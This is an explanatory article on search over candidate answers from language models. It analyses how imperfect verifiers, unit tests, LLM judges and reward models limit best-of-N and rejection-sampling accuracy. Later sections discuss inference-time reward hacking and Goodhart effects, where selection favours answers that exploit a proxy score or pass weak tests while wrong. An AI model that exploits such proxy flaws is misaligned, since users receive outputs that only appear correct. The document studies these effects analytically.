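# How reward-model accuracy limits search over candidate answers, and why self-scored search levels off

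## What does a reward model do when a language model searches over candidate answers?

Search over candidate answers is a family of techniques for improving a language model's results without changing the model. A language model draws each next piece of text at random from a probability distribution, so the same question can give a different answer every time. A search procedure collects many answers, or beginnings of answers, scores them, and returns one answer. Researchers call this test-time or inference-time scaling because the extra computation happens when someone uses the model, not during training.

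The language model that writes the answers is the *generator*, and each answer is a *candidate*. The *verifier* is anything that scores candidates or accepts and rejects them. In the simplest arrangement, described in *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026), the generator produces all the candidates and the verifier selects the one the user receives.

### Exact checkers and learned reward models

Verifiers differ in how much they guarantee about an answer they accept. A proof checker such as Lean tests every step of a proof written in a formal language against the rules of logic, so if it accepts the proof, the formal statement holds. Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones, so they show how the program behaves only on those inputs. A *reward model* is a neural network trained on examples to predict how good an answer is, or how likely it is to be correct.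 Emadi (2026), in *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?*, distinguishes a proof checker, which certifies, from a reward model, which makes predictions whose errors can depend on the kind of answer being scored.

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) built an early and influential reward model of this sort in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They first trained a generator briefly on grade-school arithmetic problems. They then drew 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each by whether its final answer was right, and trained a second network, the verifier, to predict the label. At test time they drew 100 solutions to a new problem and returned the one the verifier rated most likely to be correct. When trained on the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter generator with a verifier slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model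 that answered once.

A weakness of this recipe is that the training data counts a solution as correct if it reaches the right number, even through faulty reasoning. Cobbe and colleagues also found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than the reverse, and suspected that the verifier often relied on coarse cues instead of checking the argument. A reward model therefore gives a *proxy score*, which stands in for the *true quality* that the user wants. The two usually agree, which is why the method works, but they can disagree on individual candidates.

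### What the score decides in each search method

In *best-of-N*, the generator writes N complete answers, the reward model scores each one, and the procedure returns the answer with the highest proxy score. The score affects only this final choice. Only the top of the ranking matters, so a reward model that sorts the bottom ninety candidates perfectly still fails if it ranks the wrong candidate first.

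*Rejection sampling* replaces the ranking with a threshold. The generator writes answers one at a time until one scores high enough, and the procedure returns that answer. With unit tests, the threshold is usually a pass on every test. A wrong answer that meets the threshold ends the search, even if the next answer would have been right.

*Majority vote* needs no separate verifier. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced the procedure, which samples several chains of reasoning and returns the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning behind it. A candidate's score is in effect the number of other candidates that agree with it. Majority vote is therefore a simple case of a self-generated reward, a score that comes from the generator's own output. Hybrid methods weight each vote by a reward model's score.

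*Beam search* applies the score before any answer is complete. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested a version in which the generator writes, for example, 16 possible first steps. The procedure keeps the 4 with the highest scores, has the generator write 4 continuations of each, and repeats the cycle with the new set of 16 until the solutions end. This requires a process reward model, which scores partial answers step by step. Scoring errors also do harm in a new way, because dropping a good beginning removes every answer that would have developed from it.

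*Monte Carlo tree search* also works on partial answers, but records the branches it has tried. Each round starts at the question and follows branches by a rule that favors high average scores and few previous visits. It then adds a new step, scores the result (sometimes only after completing the answer), and uses that score to update the average for every step along the path. The scores therefore guide where the search goes next, but a branch that starts poorly can still get another visit. Snell and colleagues tested lookahead search, a simpler variant that writes a few steps ahead before judging the current one and omits the random exploration.

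*Iterative refinement* repeatedly revises one answer. In *Self-Refine* (2023), the same language model drafts an answer, writes feedback on it and uses the feedback to revise it, repeating the last two steps until it meets a stopping condition. A score can be used to decide when to stop and which version to return. The choice of version matters because a revision can make the answer worse. The revision model that Snell and colleagues trained turned about 38% of its correct answers into incorrect ones at the next revision, so they had a verifier or a vote choose among all the versions instead of returning the last.

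None of the six methods changes the generator's weights. In *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) contrast this with reinforcement learning, where a reward changes the model's weights and so affects its later answers to other questions. A search reward guides only the work on the current problem.

### Coverage and selection

A search can fail because no candidate was right, or because a right candidate was there and the procedure returned another. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, writes the chance of success accordingly as a product:

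$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{a correct candidate exists}) \times P(\text{it is selected} \mid \text{it exists})$$

The first factor is *coverage*. The second measures selection and depends on the verifier. The two are easiest to separate in best-of-N and majority vote, where the candidates are complete before scoring begins. In beam search and tree search, the score also affects which candidates enter the pool, so a verifier's errors can lower both factors.

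The standard illustration is *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), which drew 10,000 answers to each of 128 competition problems from the MATH dataset. It used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model Meta released in 2024. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, reached 98%. In Iyengar's analysis of the same stored samples, the accuracy of majority vote stayed near 43%. For more than half of the problems, the samples included a correct answer but the vote chose a wrong one. Current systems are far stronger, so these figures now matter only for their pattern.

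Brown and colleagues compared three ways of selecting an answer: majority vote, best-of-N with a reward model that ranked highly on a public leaderboard for reasoning, and a vote weighted by that model's scores. Success levelled off at around 100 samples with all three. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, while the success rate of the most improved method rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%. Dividing success by coverage gives the second factor of the product, which fell from about 0.49 to 0.42 over the same range. This decline in the reliability of selection nearly cancelled the gain in coverage.

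Brown and colleagues checked by hand whether correct answers on GSM8K, the grade-school maths set built by Cobbe and colleagues, were lucky guesses, with nothing in the reasoning for a verifier to recognise. They read 105 chains of reasoning that ended in the right answer and judged over 90% of them sound, with similar results on problems the model rarely solved. The sample is small and the benchmark is easier, but the result suggests that the selectors missed usable evidence in the candidate answers.

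Programming tasks allow a finer breakdown, because one can ask how well *any* rule could have chosen on the basis of the test results. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) does this for CodeT, a method that selects among programs using automatically generated tests, with 500 candidates per task. Subtracting its published figures from one another accounts for every task:

| Benchmark | Correct program returned | Lost by the selection rule | Lost because the tests could not separate right from wrong | No correct candidate |
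|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 77.5% | 6.7% | 6.5% | 9.3% |
| HumanEval+ | 84.1% | 4.4% | 5.4% | 6.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | 26.3% | 7.7% | 8.9% | 57.1% |
| BigCodeBench | 54.7% | 7.0% | 18.6% | 19.7% |

On LiveCodeBench, a perfect verifier would have added fewer than 17 points, because the generator never produced a correct program for 57% of the tasks. On BigCodeBench, the tests were a large part of the problem because right and wrong programs often behaved identically on them, and a better way of counting passes cannot fix that. So poor selection is not always the main obstacle, and finding out what is requires measurement.

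### Why coverage grows with sampling

For a single problem the arithmetic is simple. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If the generator solves a problem once in a hundred attempts on average, it has a 63% chance of producing at least one correct answer in 100 attempts, and a chance above 99.99% in 1,000. The chance that every attempt fails decays exponentially with the number of attempts.

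A benchmark behaves differently because its problems differ in difficulty. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves MATH problems on 27% of attempts on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would give a coverage of 96%. Iyengar calculates a coverage of 61% from the measured success rate of each problem. This is lower because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out what this does to the curve. On each problem they found the exponential decay that the formula predicts. Averaged over the benchmark, the failure rate instead fell roughly as a power law, proportional to $k^{-b}$ for some constant b. They proved that for large k such a law appears when the number of very hard problems thins out in a particular way as p approaches zero (in proportion to $p^{b-1}$),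 and, under mild conditions, only then. Suppose, for an easy case, that success rates lie evenly between 0 and 1. The share of problems still unsolved after k attempts is then

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k\,dp = \frac{1}{k+1},$$

which is about 9% after 10 attempts, 1% after 100 and 0.1% after 1,000. The easy problems drop out early, and the remaining failures sit in problems that need ever more attempts.

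Coverage can still grow dramatically with more samples. Brown and colleagues raised the coverage of Pythia-160M, a tiny model even in 2024, from 0.27% to 57% on MATH with 10,000 samples. Where an automatic checker exists, higher coverage means more solved tasks. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues with test suites, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct went from solving 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. But every Pythia model they tried on the programming set CodeContests still had zero coverage after 10,000 samples.

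Coverage doesn't measure how well a system selects among candidates, because computing it requires looking up the right answer. If a generator picks at random among four options on a multiple-choice question, there is a 99.7% chance that the correct option appears at least once in 20 draws. But the draws carry no information about which option is correct, so any choice based on them is right one time in four. Brown and colleagues point out that any model that gives every possible text a non-zero probability, even one that generates text at random, would reach perfect coverage with unlimited samples.

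Under majority vote, the chance of selecting the correct answer can fall as coverage rises. Suppose the generator gives the correct answer 20% of the time, one particular wrong answer 30% of the time, and many different wrong answers the rest of the time. Coverage is 98.8% after 20 samples and keeps rising. But the vote also becomes more likely to choose the common wrong answer, because the share of votes each answer gets moves closer to its true frequency. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, proved that as samples increase, the accuracy of the vote over a benchmark tends to the share of problems whose most common answer is correct. On 500 MATH problems with the 1-billion-parameter Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, they measured that share at 45%, and the vote was close to it by about 64 samples. Coverage after 256 samples was 88%. Best-of-N does not have this limit, because a good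 reward model can pick out a correct answer that appears only once.

### Slower gains, a level ceiling and a decline

When the accuracy of the returned answer stops rising as it did at first, three different things may be happening. The first possibility is that accuracy is still rising, but more slowly. This happens even with a perfect checker, for the reason just given. In the evenly distributed example, going from 10 to 100 attempts adds about 8 points of coverage, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds less than one.

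Accuracy may instead approach a fixed level below coverage. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) showed that a verifier that sometimes accepts wrong answers imposes such a ceiling on repeated sampling, however large the budget. Over a small range of budgets, a ceiling is easy to mistake for slow growth. In experiments with a simulated, imperfect verifier, Iyengar fitted a power law to 32 samples per problem and extrapolated it to budgets of up to 8,192. The forecast kept rising after accuracy had flattened, and its average error was 7.6 percentage points, compared with 1.9 for a formula that included the ceiling.

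Accuracy may also fall as the number of candidates grows. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues found that results with their 6-billion-parameter verifier improved up to about 400 candidates per problem and then got worse. They attributed the decline to larger pools being more likely to contain a wrong solution that happens to score very highly, which best-of-N then returns.

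## Why do a verifier's errors cap accuracy however many answers are sampled?

The ceiling Stroebl and colleagues described follows from a short calculation. It covers one question whose answers are either right or wrong, and a verifier that accepts or rejects each answer. The generator is right with probability p. The verifier accepts a correct answer with probability t, its *true-positive rate*, and a wrong answer with probability f, its *false-positive rate*. The attempts are independent.

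### The success formula

On each attempt, the generator writes a correct answer that the verifier accepts with probability a = tp. The verifier accepts something, right or wrong, with probability s = tp + f(1−p). Rejection sampling returns the first accepted answer, so it succeeds on attempt k if the verifier rejects k−1 answers in a row and then accepts a correct one. The probability of that is $(1-s)^{k-1}a$, and adding up the first N attempts gives

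$$S_N=\sum_{k=1}^{N}(1-s)^{k-1}a=\frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right).$$

If the verifier rejects all N answers, the search fails. Iyengar proves that the same formula holds for a procedure that draws all N answers first and picks at random among the accepted ones. Picking this way is equivalent to shuffling the answers and taking the first accepted one.

The bracket is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one answer, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The fraction a/s is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and it does not depend on N. Accuracy therefore cannot exceed a/s, the *precision ceiling*. Another attempt matters only if the verifier has rejected all the earlier ones, and an answer accepted on the hundredth attempt is no more likely to be correct than one accepted on the first.

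Suppose the generator is right 30% of the time, and the verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. Then 34% of all answers are accepted, and 27% are both accepted and correct, so the ceiling on accuracy is 0.27/0.34, or about 79%. Halving the false-positive rate to 5% raises the ceiling to about 89%.

| Attempts | Coverage | Accuracy with f = 0.10 | Accuracy with f = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
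| 1 | 30% | 27% | 27% |
| 5 | 83% | 69% | 74% |
| 10 | 97% | 78% | 86% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 79% | 89% |

Harder questions have much lower ceilings. If the generator is right only 2% of the time, the same verifier with f = 0.10 gives a ceiling of 16%, although 100 attempts have an 87% chance of including a correct answer. The reason is clearer in terms of odds, the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. For an accepted answer these are

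$$\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{t}{f}.$$

The verifier's acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by t/f, the true-positive rate divided by the false-positive rate, which is 9 here for every question. On a hard question, the initial odds are so low that most accepted answers are still wrong. A 90% ceiling would require a false-positive rate of about 4% on the question the generator gets right 30% of the time, and about 0.2% on the one it gets right 2% of the time.

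Rejecting correct answers does less damage than accepting wrong ones, provided the generator can try again. Raising t from 0.9 to 1 in the first example lifts the ceiling only from 79% to 81%. But with a single attempt, every correct answer that the verifier rejects becomes a failure. Iyengar analysed a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of 500 real software issues. When the agent had one attempt per issue, requiring a score of at least 0.5 from an LLM verifier lowered the share of resolved issues from 32.5% to 25.1%.

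*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) analyses this kind of accept-or-retry sampling in terms of t − f. Its result gives a gain of p(1−p)(t−f)/s over a single unfiltered answer when there is no limit on how far selection may shift the generator's answers. The gain is zero if the verifier accepts right and wrong answers equally often.

The formula gives the ceiling for a single question. A benchmark's ceiling is the average of its questions' ceilings, which can be far from the ceiling calculated from their average p. For the two questions above, with p at 0.3 and 0.02, the average ceiling is 47%, but putting the average p of 0.16 into the formula gives 63%.

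The false-positive rate also affects how soon the levelling-off becomes visible. Iyengar shows that if t and f are both at least 10% on every question, accuracy comes within 1% of the ceiling (in relative terms) by 44 attempts. If f is close to zero on many questions, accuracy can approach the ceiling much more slowly. Over N attempts, false positives lower accuracy by at most N × f compared with a verifier that has the same t but never accepts a wrong answer. If f is 0.1%, the loss over ten attempts is at most one percentage point, so a small trial could easily miss the false positives.

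### Unit tests that pass wrong programs

Stroebl and colleagues measured precision ceilings on two collections of short Python tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. Each task comes with a few tests, and the extended versions HumanEval+ and MBPP+ add many more. They used the original tests as the verifier and counted a program as correct only if it passed the extended set. They drew at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval+, and 50 on MBPP+.

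One task asks for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A model's program did this but also rounded every number down to an integer. The original tests contained only integers, so the program passed. It failed the extended tests, which included decimals.

The weaker the model, the larger the share of its passing programs that were wrong, and the relationship was close to linear across several families of models. For many of the weaker models, the ceiling was below the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, so they could not have matched it however many programs they sampled against these tests. Tasks with poor tests accounted for most of the effect.

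Iyengar reanalysed the HumanEval samples and found that the false-positive rate rose with the strength of the model, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Iyengar describes this as a replication, though it seems to contradict Stroebl and colleagues. The two results use different denominators. Iyengar's rate is the share of *wrong* programs that pass, which is f in the success formula. Stroebl and colleagues plotted the share of *passing* programs that are right, which is the ceiling itself. A strong model's wrong programs pass the tests more often, but it writes far fewer of them, so its ceiling can still be higher. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and a strong one 90%, and the tests accept every correct program. With false-positive rates of 1.5% and 31%, their ceilings are 88% and 97%.

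Reward models showed a similar pattern, but it depended on where the threshold was set. Iyengar compared two generators on MATH-500, a 500-problem selection from MATH. With a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models accepted a larger share of the stronger generator's wrong answers. When the threshold was adjusted so that 90% of each generator's correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did. This adjustment can't be made for a fixed set of unit tests, because it has no threshold.

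### How many attempts are worth making?

Under the success formula, more attempts never lower accuracy. But a wrong program can be worse than no program, for example if it adds a security flaw to working software. Stroebl and colleagues therefore gave each search one point for returning a correct program, nothing for returning no program, and a penalty for returning a wrong one. They tried penalties from 0 to 8 points, using 200 stored samples per HumanEval task in 1,000 random orders.

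With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models in the main comparison, even though making more attempts carried no penalty. With a high enough penalty, the best number was zero.

A program that passes the tests on a later attempt is more likely to be wrong, because the tasks still unsolved by then are mostly hard. A simple model in the paper's appendix illustrates this with values measured for Llama 3.1 8B. In the model, 58% of tasks are easy, with an 87% chance of a correct program per attempt, and the other 42% are hard, with a 13% chance. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. On the first attempt, the search returns a correct program 56% of the time and a wrong one 11% of the time. If the tests reject the first two attempts, the third returns a correct program 15% of the time and a wrong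 one 21% of the time. So if returning a wrong program does as much harm as returning a correct one does good, the search should stop after two attempts.

The best number of attempts varied between models. For Llama 3.1 70B, the share of accepted programs that were wrong rose steeply with the number of attempts. For the Code Llama and Command models it rose slowly, which made many more attempts worthwhile when the penalty was low. Stroebl and colleagues found no intuitive reason for this difference.

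### Tests that a model writes, and tests for real software

People wrote the tests in these experiments. When a new task has no tests, a system may have to generate its own, and Stroebl and colleagues left open how that would change their findings. A model may misunderstand the task in the same way when writing the program and the tests. In the success formula, f would then be high for the wrong answers that the generator tends to produce.

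In *Verification Trap*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) created such shared misunderstandings on purpose by adding a misleading sentence to each task description. They left the task itself and the hidden tests for correctness unchanged. They then drew 64 programs per task and selected one using model-written tests. For Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on HumanEval+, the misleading sentence lowered coverage from 90.5% to 84.0% and the share of tasks where the selected program was correct from 85.8% to 72.0%. More than half of that 13.8-point drop therefore came from worse selection.

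The model had also written fewer tests that contradicted the false statement. When He and colleagues removed that statement from the test-writing prompt but kept the same programs, selection by the tests missed correct programs less often. This is good evidence that the shared mistake was one cause of the misses. The size of the effect is weaker evidence about ordinary use, where nobody deliberately adds false statements. But even with the original descriptions, selection by model-written tests missed an available correct program on 4% to 21% of tasks, depending on the model and benchmark.

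Human-written tests for real software have gaps too. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes tests that never run some of the code a patch affects, and tests that run it but check its behavior only superficially. The share of passing patches counted as wrong depends on the standard used to judge them. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three systems on SWE-bench Verified that found an average of 7.8% of passing patches were incorrect. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that the stricter tests in SWE-ABS rejected 2,184 of 11,041 passing submissions, or about 20%.

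Stricter tests can also reject valid work. Before their main evaluation, the SWE-ABS researchers found 53 tasks whose new tests depended on particular behavior of the reference solution, and they revised or removed those tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) uses the strictest standard and reports the largest figure, finding that project maintainers would turn down roughly half of the passing patches from agents of mid-2024 to late 2025. Maintainers can turn down a patch for reasons other than incorrect behavior, so this figure does not estimate the same error rate.

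### When more judges help

One way to reduce false positives is to ask several LLM judges and accept only the answers that most of them accept. This works very well if the judges make independent errors. A majority of three judges, each with t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, then accepts 97.2% of correct answers and 2.8% of wrong ones, which raises the ceiling in the p = 0.3 example from 79% to 94%.

Judges often make the same mistakes, though. Iyengar works out what happens in that case. Let T₁ and F₁ be the true- and false-positive rates of a single judge call, and Tₖ and Fₖ those of a majority of k calls. The majority has a lower ceiling than the single call exactly when

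$$\frac{F_k}{F_1}>\frac{T_k}{T_1}.$$

Voting hurts when it raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of correct ones. This can happen because a large panel will almost always accept an answer that 75% of judge calls accept, whether it is right or wrong.

In Iyengar's example, 60% of wrong answers each pass 75% of judge calls, and the rest each pass 5%. A single call accepts 47% of wrong answers on average, and a very large panel accepts 60%. Suppose judges always accept 90% of the correct answers and always reject the other 10%, so voting does not change how many correct answers are accepted. With p = 0.4, replacing a single call with the panel lowers the ceiling from 56% to 50%. However, a panel that accepts more wrong answers can still raise the ceiling if it accepts enough additional correct ones. For example, if every correct answer instead passes 60% of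 calls, a large panel accepts all of them, and the ceiling rises from 46% to 53%.

Iyengar then tested the condition on stored answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and the verdicts of eight LLM judges, with each call going to a randomly chosen judge. On MATH-500, using nine calls instead of one raised the acceptance rate for wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, a factor of 1.05, and for correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, a factor of 1.03. The ceiling fell on 61% of problems, but the average ceiling hardly changed, and measured accuracy changed by no more than 0.3 points. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges.

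The same judges did better on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. With nine calls, they accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers and slightly more correct ones. The ceiling rose on 86% of questions, and accuracy with 64 candidates rose by 4.8 points. So a panel's value depends on how its judges' errors overlap on the task, and each judge's accuracy is not enough to predict it.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) estimated how many independent votes a panel of judges is worth. If the errors of k judges have an average pairwise correlation r, the panel is worth about k/(1+(k−1)r) votes. The errors of nine models from seven families had an average correlation of 0.39 on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, so the panel was worth 2.2 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the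 time and its best member 71.8%. On two related datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

Some of this overlap may come from the questions. Kohli took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the right answer, but the annotators disagreed on many items. Several judges could therefore be marked wrong for the same reasonable reading. However, Kohli found about the same number of effective votes on a different task, in which the judges chose the better of two responses.

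### Scores, thresholds and the ROC curve

Reward models and many LLM judges give a score, so the user can choose the threshold for accepting an answer. Each threshold has its own true-positive rate t and false-positive rate f. The *ROC curve* plots t on the vertical axis against f on the horizontal axis for every threshold. A threshold low enough to accept every answer makes both rates 1, at the top right of the plot. Raising the threshold moves the point towards the origin.

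Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) proved in *ROC-n-reroll* that, for a given question, this curve and the generator's accuracy p fully determine the accuracy of both rejection sampling and best-of-N. For rejection sampling, this follows from the success formula. With a fixed threshold and no limit on attempts, accuracy equals the precision ceiling at that threshold, and the search takes 1/s attempts on average. The ceiling depends on t/f, the slope of the line from the origin to the chosen point on the curve.

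A larger budget allows a stricter threshold, so the ceiling itself can move. As the threshold tightens, t/f approaches the slope of the ROC curve at the origin. Writing m for this slope, accuracy approaches

$$\frac{mp}{mp+(1-p)}.$$

With p = 0.3 and m = 9, the limit is again 79%. Only the highest scores matter, because m measures how much more often correct answers reach those scores than wrong ones do. The exception to the limit is when some correct answers score higher than every wrong answer. The curve then starts above the origin, and accuracy can reach 100%.

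Best-of-N has no threshold, but it ends up at the same limit. It fails when a wrong answer outscores the other N−1. Let ψ(f) be the probability that a random answer scores below the threshold whose false-positive rate is f:

$$\psi(f)=(1-p)(1-f)+p\,(1-t(f)).$$

Any of the N answers could be the wrong winner, and each is wrong with probability 1−p. If the threshold sits exactly at a random wrong answer's score, the false-positive rate is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Averaging over these possibilities gives

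$$\text{accuracy}=1-(1-p)\,N\int_0^1\psi(f)^{N-1}\,df.$$

For large N, the power makes the integrand negligible except near the origin, where ψ is close to 1. For N = 2, the formula reduces to p² + 2p(1−p)A, where A is the area under the whole ROC curve, which is the chance that a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one. Accuracy therefore depends on how well the verifier ranks answers overall when N is small, and on how reliable its highest scores are when N is large.

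Dorner and colleagues also connect this limit to reinforcement learning, which can use the verifier's accept-or-reject verdict as its reward, usually with a penalty for moving away from the original model. As the penalty shrinks to zero, the best possible model produces the same distribution of answers as rejection sampling. Training against an imperfect verifier may therefore have the same accuracy limit.

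### Why small trials cannot predict large searches

Three invented verifiers show how misleading a small trial can be. On a question with p = 0.3, all three have the same ROC curve from the point f = 0.1, t = 0.9 up to the top right. They differ only at stricter thresholds. With the first, the curve is a straight line from the origin to that point, so every score in this range is equally reliable. With the second, half of the correct answers outscore every wrong answer. With the third, the top 2% of wrong answers outscore every correct one. Straight lines complete the second and third curves. The formula above gives these accuracies for best-of-N:

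| Highest scores | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 10 | N = 100 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally reliable | 30% | 47% | 78% | 79% | 79% |
| Always correct | 30% | 48% | 92% | over 99.9% | 100% |
| Always wrong | 30% | 46% | 71% | 20% | 0% |

With two candidates, the verifiers are within two points of each other. Rejection sampling would show no difference between them until the threshold was strict enough to require more than about three attempts on average.

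Dorner and colleagues proved that this problem is general. Without further knowledge of the ROC curve, results up to a given budget are compatible with a final accuracy of 0% or 100%. Even if higher scores are never less reliable, rejection sampling that is still improving could level off at its current accuracy or rise to 100%. Measuring the curve directly at the highest scores would help, but this requires many labelled answers because few answers score that high.

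They tested the theory on GSM8K and MATH500 (also written MATH-500), using Qwen3 and Llama models as generators and verifiers. The verifier reasoned about an answer and then rated it from 0 to 10, and in most tests the final score was the average of five ratings. For a few questions, the researchers drew and scored 1,000 answers, estimated the ROC curve and compared the predicted accuracy with simulated searches. The predictions were very close, but the test is weaker because the same 1,000 answers supplied both the curve and the simulated searches. On one GSM8K question, different verifiers gave almost identical best-of-N results up to N = 3 and then separated, much as the invented verifiers did.

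The tests on whole datasets matter more than the proofs because the proofs cover only one question at a time. With Qwen3-1.7B as the generator, verifiers with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters gave the same accuracy on GSM8K at small budgets but noticeably different accuracy at larger ones. This result supports the warning about extrapolation, although it comes from one small generator and two verifiers of the same family.

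On both datasets, rejection sampling beat best-of-N at small budgets for the same average number of samples, and best-of-N caught up at larger ones. Rejection sampling does better because it stops when the verifier accepts an early answer, which saves samples for runs whose early answers are rejected. For the first invented verifier, it reaches 79% with an average of 2.9 attempts, whereas best-of-3 reaches 58%. But the user cannot fix the number of attempts in advance or easily run them in parallel.

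### When the curve levels off and when it falls

Whether accuracy can fall as more answers are sampled depends on the shape of the ROC curve. The slope at a given threshold measures how much more likely a correct answer is than a wrong one to receive that score. A concave curve never gets steeper from left to right, so a higher score never means a lower chance of being correct. Dorner and colleagues proved that when the curve is concave, best-of-N accuracy never falls as N increases. It approaches the limit set by the slope at the origin.

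Accuracy can fall as more answers are sampled only if, over some range of scores, higher-scored answers are less likely to be right. The third invented verifier has this problem among its highest-scored answers, so its accuracy peaks at about 71% with eight candidates and then falls towards zero. The theorem applies only to answers that are right or wrong, not to graded quality.

Iyengar reaches the same limit with a different argument. As N grows, the accuracy of best-of-N approaches the share of correct answers among those with the highest scores. Choosing at random from all answers above a threshold instead gives an accuracy equal to the average share of correct answers above that threshold. Which method is more accurate depends on the verifier and the task.

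Iyengar compared the two approaches using scores from Weaver, a system that combines many imperfect verifiers. On MATH-500, the answer with the highest Weaver score was right 86% to 93% of the time with 4 to 64 candidates, compared with about 81% for selection by LLM judges. On GPQA, the highest-scoring answer was right about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% for an answer chosen at random from those that passed a single judge call.

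## When do more samples make the chosen answer worse?

For many requests, such as summarising a report or giving advice, answers vary in quality rather than being right or wrong. The reward model then predicts how good each answer is, and best-of-N is meant to return one that is much better than typical. As with right-or-wrong answers, the effect of a large N depends mainly on how reliable the highest scores are.

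### Random noise slows the gain but cannot reverse it

Suppose the true quality of a generator's answers follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The proxy score is the true quality plus an error, which is also normal, averages zero and is independent of the quality. If the correlation between score and quality is ρ, answers that score z standard deviations above the mean have an average quality of ρz. The expected quality of the answer that best-of-N returns is therefore

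$$\rho\, m_N,$$

where $m_N$ is the average maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution.

For N = 1,000, $m_N$ is about 3.24, so with a correlation of 0.5 the chosen answer is 1.62 standard deviations better than a typical one. A perfect scorer would need only about 12 candidates to do as well. The noise slows the gain but never stops or reverses it. The gain grows roughly in proportion to the square root of log N, so each tenfold increase in candidates adds a little less than the one before.

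The winning score also overstates the winner's quality. At a correlation of 0.5, the error has three times the variance of the quality, so on average three quarters of a high score is error. With 1,000 candidates, the winner's score is about 6.5 and its quality about 1.6. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

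Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become unreliable once people optimize for it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four forms. In the *regressional* form, selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this form as seemingly the easiest to beat, because Bayes' rule can correct the estimate. In the example, the correction divides every score by four. The corrected scores predict quality accurately, but their ranking is unchanged, so best-of-N still returns the same answer.

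### Rare, very large errors can wipe out the gain

Very large errors are extremely rare in a normal distribution. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) worked out what happens when such errors are more common. They modelled search as rejection sampling with an ever stricter threshold, and again assumed the score was quality plus an independent error.

If the chance of a large error shrinks fast enough, as it does in a normal distribution, and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of accepted answers grows without limit as the score threshold for acceptance rises. If the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the chance of an extreme error shrinks more slowly than any exponential, and extreme quality is much rarer than extreme error, the average quality returns to that of an unselected answer. An extreme score then almost always comes from an extreme error,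 so it carries almost no information about quality. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) found that score and quality can even be negatively correlated among the top scores if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the quality.

A rare fault can have the same effect. Suppose the reward model from the Gaussian example misreads one answer in a thousand, whatever its quality, and adds a random amount so large that the answer's quality no longer affects its rank. The expected quality of the chosen answer, in standard deviations, is then as follows:

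| Candidates | Perfect scorer | Normal error, correlation 0.5 | Same error plus the rare fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 1.13 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 0.60 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.93 | 0.00 |

With 100 candidates, there is a 90% chance that none triggers the fault, but with 10,000, at least one almost certainly does, and the search picks it. On average, the result is then no better than taking the first answer. As long as the error is independent of quality, best-of-N cannot do worse on average than a random choice.

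Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models. One, Starling 7B-alpha, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 short texts from a Llama chat model. A direct search for high-scoring strings of text also found no extreme scores. This suggests that the errors were light-tailed too, though stronger search methods might find exceptions. Kwa and colleagues therefore suspect that the declines in earlier experiments happened because the reward model's error depended on the answer's quality.

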